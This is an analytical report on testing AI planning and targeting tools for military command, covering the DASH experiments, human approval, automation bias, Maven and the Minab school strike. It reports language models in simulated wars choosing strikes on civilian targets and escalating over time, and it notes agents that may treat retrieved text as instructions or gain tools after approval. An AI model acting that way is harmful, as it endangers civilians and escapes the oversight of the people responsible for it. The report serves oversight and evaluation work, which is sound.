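If 70% of 6,000 options are valid, 1,800 are invalid. At 90% validity, 600 would be invalid, and at 97%, 180 would be. These figures are illustrative, because the Air Force has not said whether the company with the 70% rate was one of the two that produced 6,000 solutions.

If a staff officer spent one minute on each option, checking an hour's output would take 100 hours. In practice, people will look only at the top of each list, so they need to know how often the top options are valid. The average over the whole list is a poor guide to this, because if 70% of the 300 options for each problem are valid, a good ranking could put a valid option first every time.

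The average can also hide a serious failure, in which some problems have no good options. If errors are spread evenly, each of the 20 problems has about 90 bad options and 210 good ones. But if errors share a cause, 14 problems could have only good options and the other six none at all, and the average would still be 70%. Ohlund estimated that one fix would have removed more than two-thirds of the errors, which suggests that many of them did share a cause.

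A ranking can favour bad options. If the software ignores cloud cover, it overestimates the chance that an infrared weapon will hit and ranks options that use the weapon too high. Evaluators should therefore report how often the first-ranked option was valid and how often none of the top three was valid.

Imperfect software may still give a crew more valid options than it would find alone. By Claude's figures, if the software produced ten options and 70% were valid, the crew would have about seven valid options, compared with three options in total for the unaided crew. That advantage depends on the crew rejecting the invalid options, which people often fail to do when advice comes from a machine.

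### DASH 3

In September 2025, DASH 3 tested tools that write complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team again took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in an official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that AI produced options in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time and routes. The best system's options were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

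Henley does not report how many options the evaluators scored, so 97% could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. She also does not give results for the other six teams or say whether evaluators knew which plans came from software. Reporting only the best result also exaggerates how good the tools are. If all seven tools produced valid options 85% of the time and evaluators scored 30 options from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average, just by luck. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the typical tool may have been much worse than the best.

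Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot some of this material, all of which the best software retained.

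The company that scored 97% had cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Its score therefore reflects that preparation as well as the software. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the facts or the orders changed.

The 48% is a plausible estimate of how a mixed group of operators would do with unfamiliar problems, which battle managers may well face in a war. It does not measure what an experienced joint staff could do with its own data. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, so a plan can apparently count as valid and still need work.

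The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced events such as a closed airfield or a delay themselves, a practice known as "white carding". SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls weather a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund said it was not a primary one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described, where software fails to connect a weather report to a weapon's limits.

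Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. That is encouraging, though the tools worked from a small set of documents that people had already checked. A live headquarters receives reports that conflict, arrive late or are wrong.

### The 2026 experiments and chains of tools

In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked several tools in a chain. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how one tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the equipment for each action, and another added the support needed to complete the plan. For the bridge, the tools might propose a strike, choose a bomber, and then add a tanker and a jamming aircraft. Each simulation used tools from three teams, connected by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

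One captain said a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. Some of that improvement may come from a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no validity rate, and the Air Force had not finished analysing the data when he spoke.

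Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These conditions test planning better than a fixed scenario does. The laboratory's software measured performance in every trial and showed the results to companies and operators immediately, but Henley gives no figures for speed or validity. The Air Force therefore has data that would help buyers judge the tools, and buyers with access should ask for that data.

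Validity matters more when a plan has several steps, because an error at any step can spoil the plan. If each step is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step plan is right at every step 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and a ten-step plan 74% of the time. Breaking Defense notes that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps needed for an executable plan in the Air Force's framework.

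Someone can check the finished plan and reject it if it is faulty. The table shows how many accepted plans are sound, assuming that the check never rejects a sound plan.

| Steps, each 97% right | Plans with every step right | Accepted plans that are right, if the check catches 80% of faulty ones | The same, if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 98% | 93% |
| 5 | 86% | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 74% | 93% | 78% |
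| 13 | 67% | 91% | 72% |

Errors in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. If each of the five steps fails on 3% of problems, the share of correct plans can range from 85%, when no two errors fall on the same plan, to 97%, when all five steps fail on the same problems. At that failure rate, errors that tend to fall on the same plans make the chain more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. But a tool that is 97% right with clean inputs may do worse when its inputs come from another company's software, so buyers need results from the connected chain.

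Correlation between the planner and the check is more harmful when they share mistakes. Suppose the planning software and the checking software use the same weather feed, which wrongly reports clear skies. The check will approve the infrared weapon for the same reason the planner chose it. Thunderforge could have this weakness if its automated war games rely on the planner's data and assumptions. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform war games in the coming years, so this question will come up more often.

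A check also has to cover the whole plan, as the drained vessel in Alhazmi's simulated plant showed. Similarly, a military planner who checks three strikes separately could find enough tanker fuel for each and approve them all, even though the tanker can support only two.

### Language models in simulated wars

A workable plan can still be unlawful, and the published DASH results do not report legality separately. Drinkall tested legality directly in October 2025, using three general-purpose language models. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. The strike options included five against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against purely civilian targets such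 as hospitals and refugee camps. Attacking a civilian target breaks the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
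|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation involved up to 252 choices. Llama 3.1 therefore selected a civilian target about once in 73 choices, and Gemini 2.5 about once in 280. Random selection would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so all three models mostly avoided such targets. But at these rates, a planner that offers hundreds of options an hour would still regularly produce unlawful ones. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The region made little difference.

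Expected harm also grew as the simulations went on. Drinkall used past attacks to assign each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are rough and suitable only for comparisons, but the rise is relevant to software that revises its plan after every enemy move. Testers who ask each question only once would not detect this rise.

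Drinkall adapted this design from 2024 work by Rivera and colleagues, who had language models play countries in simulated crises and scored how far they escalated. Simpler tests include Scale AI's set of 400 expert-written diplomatic scenarios and a test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders to see whether they refused. A refusal test is useful for plainly illegal orders, but it would miss the behaviour Drinkall found, because nobody had ordered those models to attack civilian targets.

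Concern about escalation in computer war games predates these experiments. In 2021 Emery suggested that very abstract games encourage escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, because they hide the human consequences from the players. His hypothesis was about how games affect people, so it does not explain why a language model escalates. But it suggests that a game's design can influence the result, whoever is playing.

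### How far simulated crises predict real use

These simulations may be poor predictors of how a military planning tool would behave. Half of the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The simulated world had no random events or uncertain information, and no human planners faced the same choices for comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. An army would also train a model for the task and have filters and staff check its output. Drinkall accepts most of these limits and does not claim to predict behaviour in a real conflict.

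The results are still useful for comparing models. All three models faced the same situations, and their average numbers of civilian strikes differed almost fourfold, so the choice of model probably affects legal risk. Drinkall also thinks such tendencies could survive retraining for military use, because it is hard to remove what a model has learned. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

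The objection that results are artificial also applies to evidence in favour of AI planners. DASH 3 was a simulation with simplified data, so a vendor who dismisses Drinkall's results on those grounds cannot treat the 97% figure as a forecast. DASH is closer to real use because its tools were built for the task and military operators worked with them, but it still measured whether plans were workable in its own scenarios.

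The absolute rates from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about a system on sale today. The method is worth repeating on any model a vendor proposes, with the vendor's own instructions and filters in place. A filter can remove every site on a list of protected places before a commander sees the options, but it cannot determine whether to strike a power station that serves both a hospital and an air base, because that depends on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

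### What "valid" leaves untested

In DASH, a plan is valid, roughly, if evaluators think it could work, assuming the scenario's facts are right and the software has understood the aim. Validity is worth measuring because an invalid plan is useless. But evaluators could judge every plan valid and still not know how the planner copes with false data, an unclear aim or an adversary who adapts.

Suppose an air force can attack from the north or the south, and the enemy can defend only one side. The chances of success are:

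| | Enemy defends the north | Enemy defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from the north | 30% | 90% |
| Attack from the south | 70% | 20% |

If the enemy has been defending the south, the software ranks the northern attack first, and evaluators will agree that it is valid. But if the software recommends the north every time, the enemy can learn this and move its defences, which cuts the chance of success to 30%. If the air force chose at random, picking the north five times in eleven, it would succeed about 52% of the time whatever the enemy did. Testers who judge one plan at a time cannot tell that a planner is too predictable, so they need an opponent who sees several rounds of plans and tries to exploit them. Ohlund said the July 2026 experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of such contests, and that future experiments would too.

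False data can make a bad plan look excellent. If an enemy sets up a decoy radar, the software may choose the right weapon, route and support for destroying it, and evaluators who rely on the same data will approve the plan. Outdated records can cause the same problem in a factory. A production schedule may satisfy every constraint but fail on the first morning because the stock records include material that staff used up last week. Testers can insert false reports and count how often the software flags them or recommends a plan that would still work if they are false.

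Software is harder to test when the aim is unclear, because several answers may be reasonable. In the DASH 3 problem of the disabled ship, a commander who cares most about the crew might evacuate them, while one who fears that an enemy will capture secret equipment might tow the ship away or sink it. A plan that suits one aim could be wrong for the other. The 97% result is weak evidence that the software can handle unclear aims, because the company's staff had already translated the written guidance for it. A better test would give the software a commander's unedited order and require it to show the constraints and the value of *w* that it inferred. The commander could then correct a misunderstanding before it affected the ranking.

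## Making human approval real

A commander who can see how software interpreted an order still needs the time and knowledge to notice a mistake in the interpretation, as does anyone who approves what an AI system proposes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, as quoted by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre. Such a promise does not ensure that the person deciding is in a position to disagree with the machine.

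### Approval, veto and no time to intervene

An organisation can arrange human control over an AI's actions in three ways. They differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing happens | An officer has to accept a strike before the order goes out |
| A person can veto an action | The action goes ahead | The AI announces a new set point and applies it after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels |
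| No person has time to intervene | The action goes ahead | A ship's gun fires by itself at an incoming missile |

People still have some control in the last case. They choose when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at, and they can switch it off afterwards, but they cannot judge the individual shot.

An operator can lose the chance to veto an AI's changes even if the software stays the same. If the AI announces 30 set-point changes an hour and the operator leaves the screen for five minutes, two or three changes will take effect unseen. A buyer who hears that a person "supervises" the system should ask how long that person has to object and what happens if they don't respond in time.

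### What an approver needs

Approvers need enough time to examine the case and still stop the action. According to the review by Richard and colleagues, studies of people who supervise remote vehicles or several vehicles at once show that the time available to intervene is among the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience.

People who approve an AI's actions also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this because their panel light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. An officer who checks an AI's target against the same database the AI used has the same problem.

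Competence here includes knowing the job and where the machine tends to fail. Richard and colleagues describe a usable mental model of the system's current state, likely next actions and performance limits. That model goes out of date when an AI agent remembers earlier work and changes its behaviour, so training an approver once is not enough.

Finally, an approver must be free to refuse. Someone who has to write a report for every refusal but can approve with one click has a reason to approve. So does a junior officer whose commander has demanded a certain number of targets by morning.

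### A thousand targets a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours. Finishing within a day would require seven people on duty at all times, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports a claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, keeping up would require 167 people at any moment, or about 500 over three shifts.

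These figures include only one check of each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend ten minutes, the work triples. If staff reject three candidates for every one they accept, they must review 4,000 to strike 1,000. But they can review a fixed target such as a barracks weeks before a war, so the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target. A buyer can use the calculation to decide what to ask a command: how many people reviewed the list, over how many days, and how many candidates they rejected.

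Even when there are enough approvers on average, cases can wait a long time. Suppose one approver clears six cases an hour. In the standard model of a queue,

average hours from arrival to decision = 1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour).

If five cases arrive each hour, each takes one hour on average, including the ten-minute review. If arrivals increase by 18%, to 5.9 an hour, the average rises to ten hours.

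The model assumes that cases arrive independently at random, that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and that the approver handles every case in order. Its averages apply once the queue has run long enough to settle. If it started empty, the busier queue would need weeks to reach its ten-hour average, and a case arriving at the end of a twelve-hour shift would take about an hour and a half. Reviews of exactly ten minutes each would roughly halve the waiting, while bursts of cases, which are likely in a battle, would lengthen it. If seven cases arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing by about one case an hour.

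An approver with a long queue is under strong pressure to skim. Cutting each review from ten minutes to five would reduce the ten-hour delay to about ten minutes. Approvers can start skimming without being told to, and the log will still show that a person approved every case.

Richard and colleagues describe this danger in a fictional headquarters whose software continually reassigns tasks as the status of units changes. The software's output determines how much each officer has to monitor, regardless of how much the staff can handle, and officers have the least time to intervene during the most intense fighting. An organisation can prevent this by setting a queue length beyond which the software must slow down, or rank cases by urgency and hold the less urgent ones. It also needs to know how many agents are producing work. A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the Agent Network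 programme described enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The best public evidence about approval at this speed comes from the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the military used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. That averages 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. This is consistent with a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. CSIS also calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show its calculation.

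*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software that ranked the targets also prepared part of the material an approver would use to check that ranking.

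The public figures show how much the military struck but give little indication of how well Maven or its users chose targets. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Neither has published how many proposed targets people rejected or how long they spent reviewing each one.

The well-known comparison between targeting cells of 20 and 2,000 people comes from the earlier exercises, not from this war. If a command could do the same work with a hundredth of the staff, each person would answer for a hundred times as many targets. The change could also remove informal checks. Staff officers notice each other's mistakes when they coordinate a plan, and Richard and colleagues warn that this verification disappears when software does the coordinating.

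### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher. The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), carried in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

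The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven as a military facility and became a recommended target for the first day.

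Several things then reduced the chance that someone would catch the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists and checking them against the operation's aims had previously taken staff hours, but much of that work now took several minutes in Maven. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. No one on those teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error.

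The officials also said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be right, because the software could have worked as the contract required while its users believed it was running a check that nobody had asked for.

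This kind of mistaken belief can make a long chain of approval ineffective. If five reviewers each check a separate source and would each notice an outdated record half the time, all five would miss it only once in 32 cases. But if they all rely on the same database entry, or assume the software has checked it, adding reviewers hardly helps. The Minab site passed through a process that traditionally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

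AI's exact role in the strike remains unknown. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that public accounts do not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Those accounts also do not show whether software or staff moved the site up the list, or what the approvers saw on their screens. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. That plausibly explains how the error began, but the reported over-reliance on Maven is a separate failure, and better data would have hidden it without fixing it.

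The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

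### Intelligence without human hands

An approver may now also receive intelligence that no analyst has looked at. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said the agency had begun to label some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that "no human hands" took part in producing or distributing these products, and that they were reaching senior levels of the government. Freedberg (2025) reports that the label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both.

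In March 2026, Tom's Hardware described this as a plan for Maven to start sending fully machine-generated intelligence to commanders by June 2026. But its quotation about human hands comes from Whitworth's talk the year before, when the practice had already begun. No public evidence has emerged of a further step in June 2026, so it is safest to treat machine-generated products as real and the June date as unconfirmed.

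The label is useful, but it doesn't replace the analyst. Suppose software searches 1,000 sites, ten of which hide a missile launcher. It finds nine of the ten, and wrongly reports a launcher at 2% of the others, or about 20 sites. The software is correct about 98% of the sites, but only about 31% of its 29 reports are right. An analyst would previously have discarded many of the false reports. An approver who now receives all 29 is the first person to examine them, and may not have the original image or the training to read it.

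Machine-generated products can also appear to confirm each other. If one program detects a launcher in an image and a second writes a threat report from that detection, the approver has two documents based on the same evidence. Each product should identify the original image and its date so that the approver can see when two reports share a source. Whitworth said that for targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation, a human may need to double-check the model.

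### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Approvers misread machines long before language models existed. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing. But crew members had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards them.

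The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays and compare readings over time to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's report recommended studying how to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. It also suggested that the crew may have identified the airliner as an F-14 because an operator left an electronic interrogation gate pointed at the airport, so that a reply from a military aircraft on the ground appeared to come from the airliner. Stress and expectation probably account for the rest of the crew's error. The crew knew that F-14s were based at that airport, and the investigators thought that people had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they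 expected.

The captain had full authority to refuse, and his ship had accurate data, but he lacked time and a way to check what his crew told him. This is evidence against the common assumption that a human approver will correct the machine when the two disagree.

Patriot air-defence crews trusted their system when they should have doubted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad, and the aircraft's friendly identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had taught them too little about spotting false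 alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow to respond. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Most of what the radars detected was friendly, so the system was likely to misclassify at least one friendly aircraft even if such errors were very rare.

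The F/A-18 was lost partly because of a default setting, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). The crews saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, so the officer had in effect approved a launch without knowing it. A buyer should therefore test what each order does in each mode, especially after staff have changed a setting to deal with an earlier accident.

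### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people can rely too much on machines, and experiments can measure how they respond to a machine's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and nothing depended on their answers, so the study does not predict how often an officer would err. But it suggests that a short course may make people more confident in AI before it makes them better at judging it.

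A later study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), found a large effect in trained professionals. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. They put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors, who scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output. The sample was small and the cases were written exercises, but the doctors had more time than a battle manager usually gets.

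Richard and colleagues' review describes the same pattern across decades of research on automation. More automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators watch it less closely. A vendor that improves its software can therefore also weaken human approval, and the change is beneficial overall only if the remaining errors are few or harmless enough.

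Showing people how a system reached its answer often helps them use it more accurately, but some explanations make people rely on the system too much, especially explanations that are hard to follow or merely make the answer seem more plausible. Studies of people supervising software and web agents suggest that they check selectively because they cannot inspect everything a fast agent does. A long explanation beside every recommendation may therefore give reviewers more to read without making them check more carefully.

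### Losing the skill to overrule

People who rarely do a job themselves may gradually lose the ability to judge how well a machine does it. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who only monitor get little practice, yet they must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the task is hardest.

There is little direct evidence from working plants, and much of the available evidence comes from simulators. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting Skill Decay*, trained people to start up a simulated waste-water plant and tested them again after a period without practice. Refresher sessions helped them retain the skill, particularly when they practised the start-up itself. The participants were not experienced operators, who would probably forget more slowly.

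Studies of other professions suggest which skills fade first. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. For an approver, losing these thinking skills is more worrying than losing manual ones, because approval is almost entirely this kind of thinking.

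A more recent warning comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one such growth in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

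Operators at the distillation column in Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves about 96 times a day. An operator hired since the AI took over may never have done this outside training. The AI has been reliable there, so the lost practice may never matter, but an owner who counts on operators to notice the AI's bad decisions should have them run the column by hand from time to time and record how well they do.

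### People also make mistakes

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that people also make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021, the American military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. On the Vincennes, a simple automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives. Requiring a person to approve everything does not make such errors less likely.

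Adding a person to a machine can make its decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as an approver does. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. An approver's value therefore depends on whether the person is better than the AI at some part of the task.

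People may still have been better than software at recognising objects when the military last disclosed figures. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time. The software has probably improved since then. Machines have a clearer advantage in tedious comparisons. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the Minab school had a website and was active on social media. Software could compare every proposed target with public maps and school websites, and send any match to a person. No staff could do that by hand for thousands of targets in a few days.

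After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but there are no published figures for how many errors they find, miss or report falsely. Some Central Command staff already assumed that Maven would warn them if anything was wrong, and the new functions could strengthen that assumption. Machine checks are most useful when they draw on different data from the original recommendation and approvers know exactly what the checks leave out. With such checks in place, it makes sense to change what the approver does, for instance by sending only the doubtful cases for a long review, but the checks are a weak reason to assume that the approver is no longer needed.

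### Signs that approval has become a formality

An organisation can find out whether its approvers are really deciding by measuring what they do.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | It is too short to read the evidence, or falls as the queue grows | The approver reviewed the case earlier |
| Refusal rate | It is well below the system's known error rate | Another check removed the errors first |
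| Evidence opened | Approvers rarely open the original image or reading | The summary already contains it |
| Planted errors | Approvers accept many of them | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |

When people approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Refusal rates need careful interpretation, though, because Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving it becomes a habit. They recommend recording refusals and the reasons for them.

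Comparing refusals with errors helps to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and later checks find that 30 were wrong. If the approver refused only ten, at least 20 of the wrong ones got through. If the approver refused 30, those may not have been the 30 wrong ones, so someone has to examine the refusals as well.

The most direct test is to plant a false recommendation, such as a target with a school next door or a set point that would overfill a tank, and see whether the approver stops it. If the approver accepts it, a separate block must keep it from reaching a weapon or a valve. Some planted cases should agree with the main database but conflict with another source. Otherwise, an approver who checks only the database would pass every test and still miss a site like Minab.

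A small test can make approvers look more reliable than they are. If they catch all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Catching all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Testers should also spread the errors across night shifts and busy periods, since an approver who catches every error when work is slow may catch far fewer with forty cases waiting.

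Freedom to refuse is harder to measure, but records of past refusals help. A buyer can ask to see the last ten recommendations that approvers refused, and ask who, if anyone, overruled each refusal and whether the delay counted against the approver. If a system has handled thousands of cases and nobody can produce ten refusals, the buyer should ask for the results of planted-error tests before accepting that a person is in control.

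## Testing the system and deciding to field it

Planted errors test the people who check an AI's proposals. An owner also needs evidence about the system that makes the proposals, and a way to decide when that evidence is good enough to field the system.

### An assurance case for one claim

For example, an AI agent might change the set point of the tank that normally stays at 80 °C. Software rejects any value outside 78–84 °C, and an independent safety system cuts the steam at 95 °C. The owner claims that no command from the agent can heat the tank to 95 °C.

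To gather evidence, engineers send the software 500 forbidden values, and it rejects them all. They also raise the set point from 78 to 84 °C forty times, and the temperature never passes 87 °C.

The owner has to explain why these tests support a claim about every future day. The owner could argue that the agent can reach the steam valve only through this software, and that the largest step the software allows still leaves 8 °C to spare. A critic could find two gaps in this argument. An agent that moved the set point up and down in time with the tank's response might cause a bigger overshoot than any single step. The engineers may also have tested only a full tank, which heats more slowly than a half-empty one. The owner can close these gaps by enforcing a minimum time between changes and repeating the tests at the lowest level the tank may reach.

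None of this evidence concerns how well the agent chooses temperatures, so the case would still hold if the owner replaced the agent. A claim that the agent saves steam would need evidence about the agent itself, which the owner would have to collect again after each replacement.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of an assurance case for AI agents. An organisation can have clear claims and plenty of test results but no good reason to think that the fielded system will behave like the tested one. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field the system. Testers produce data and judge it against criteria, while a different authority usually weighs that judgement against need, cost and schedule.

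### What 240 testing practices take for granted

The August 2026 study by Richard and colleagues is the most detailed public review of how to test AI agents for command and control. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test behind these practices, and sorted them into four groups. After comparing the assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate, they argue that agents weaken all eight.

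| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Its behaviour falls into classes, so one sample can represent each class | An agent builds new sequences of actions as it works |
| | Testers know its inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources, and may treat text it retrieves as an instruction |
| | Its connections are fixed before use | It can gain tools and subordinate agents after approval |
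| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, so small variations build up |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| | Its objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| It can be judged from its parts | Parts tested alone are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
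| It can be supervised | An operator understands it and has time to intervene | It adapts, and may act faster than people can follow |

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers save effort by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. If they group by type of order, both changes count as "reassign a unit", and they might test only the harmless one. A complete list of units and data feeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because the danger comes from the timing and what the unit was doing.

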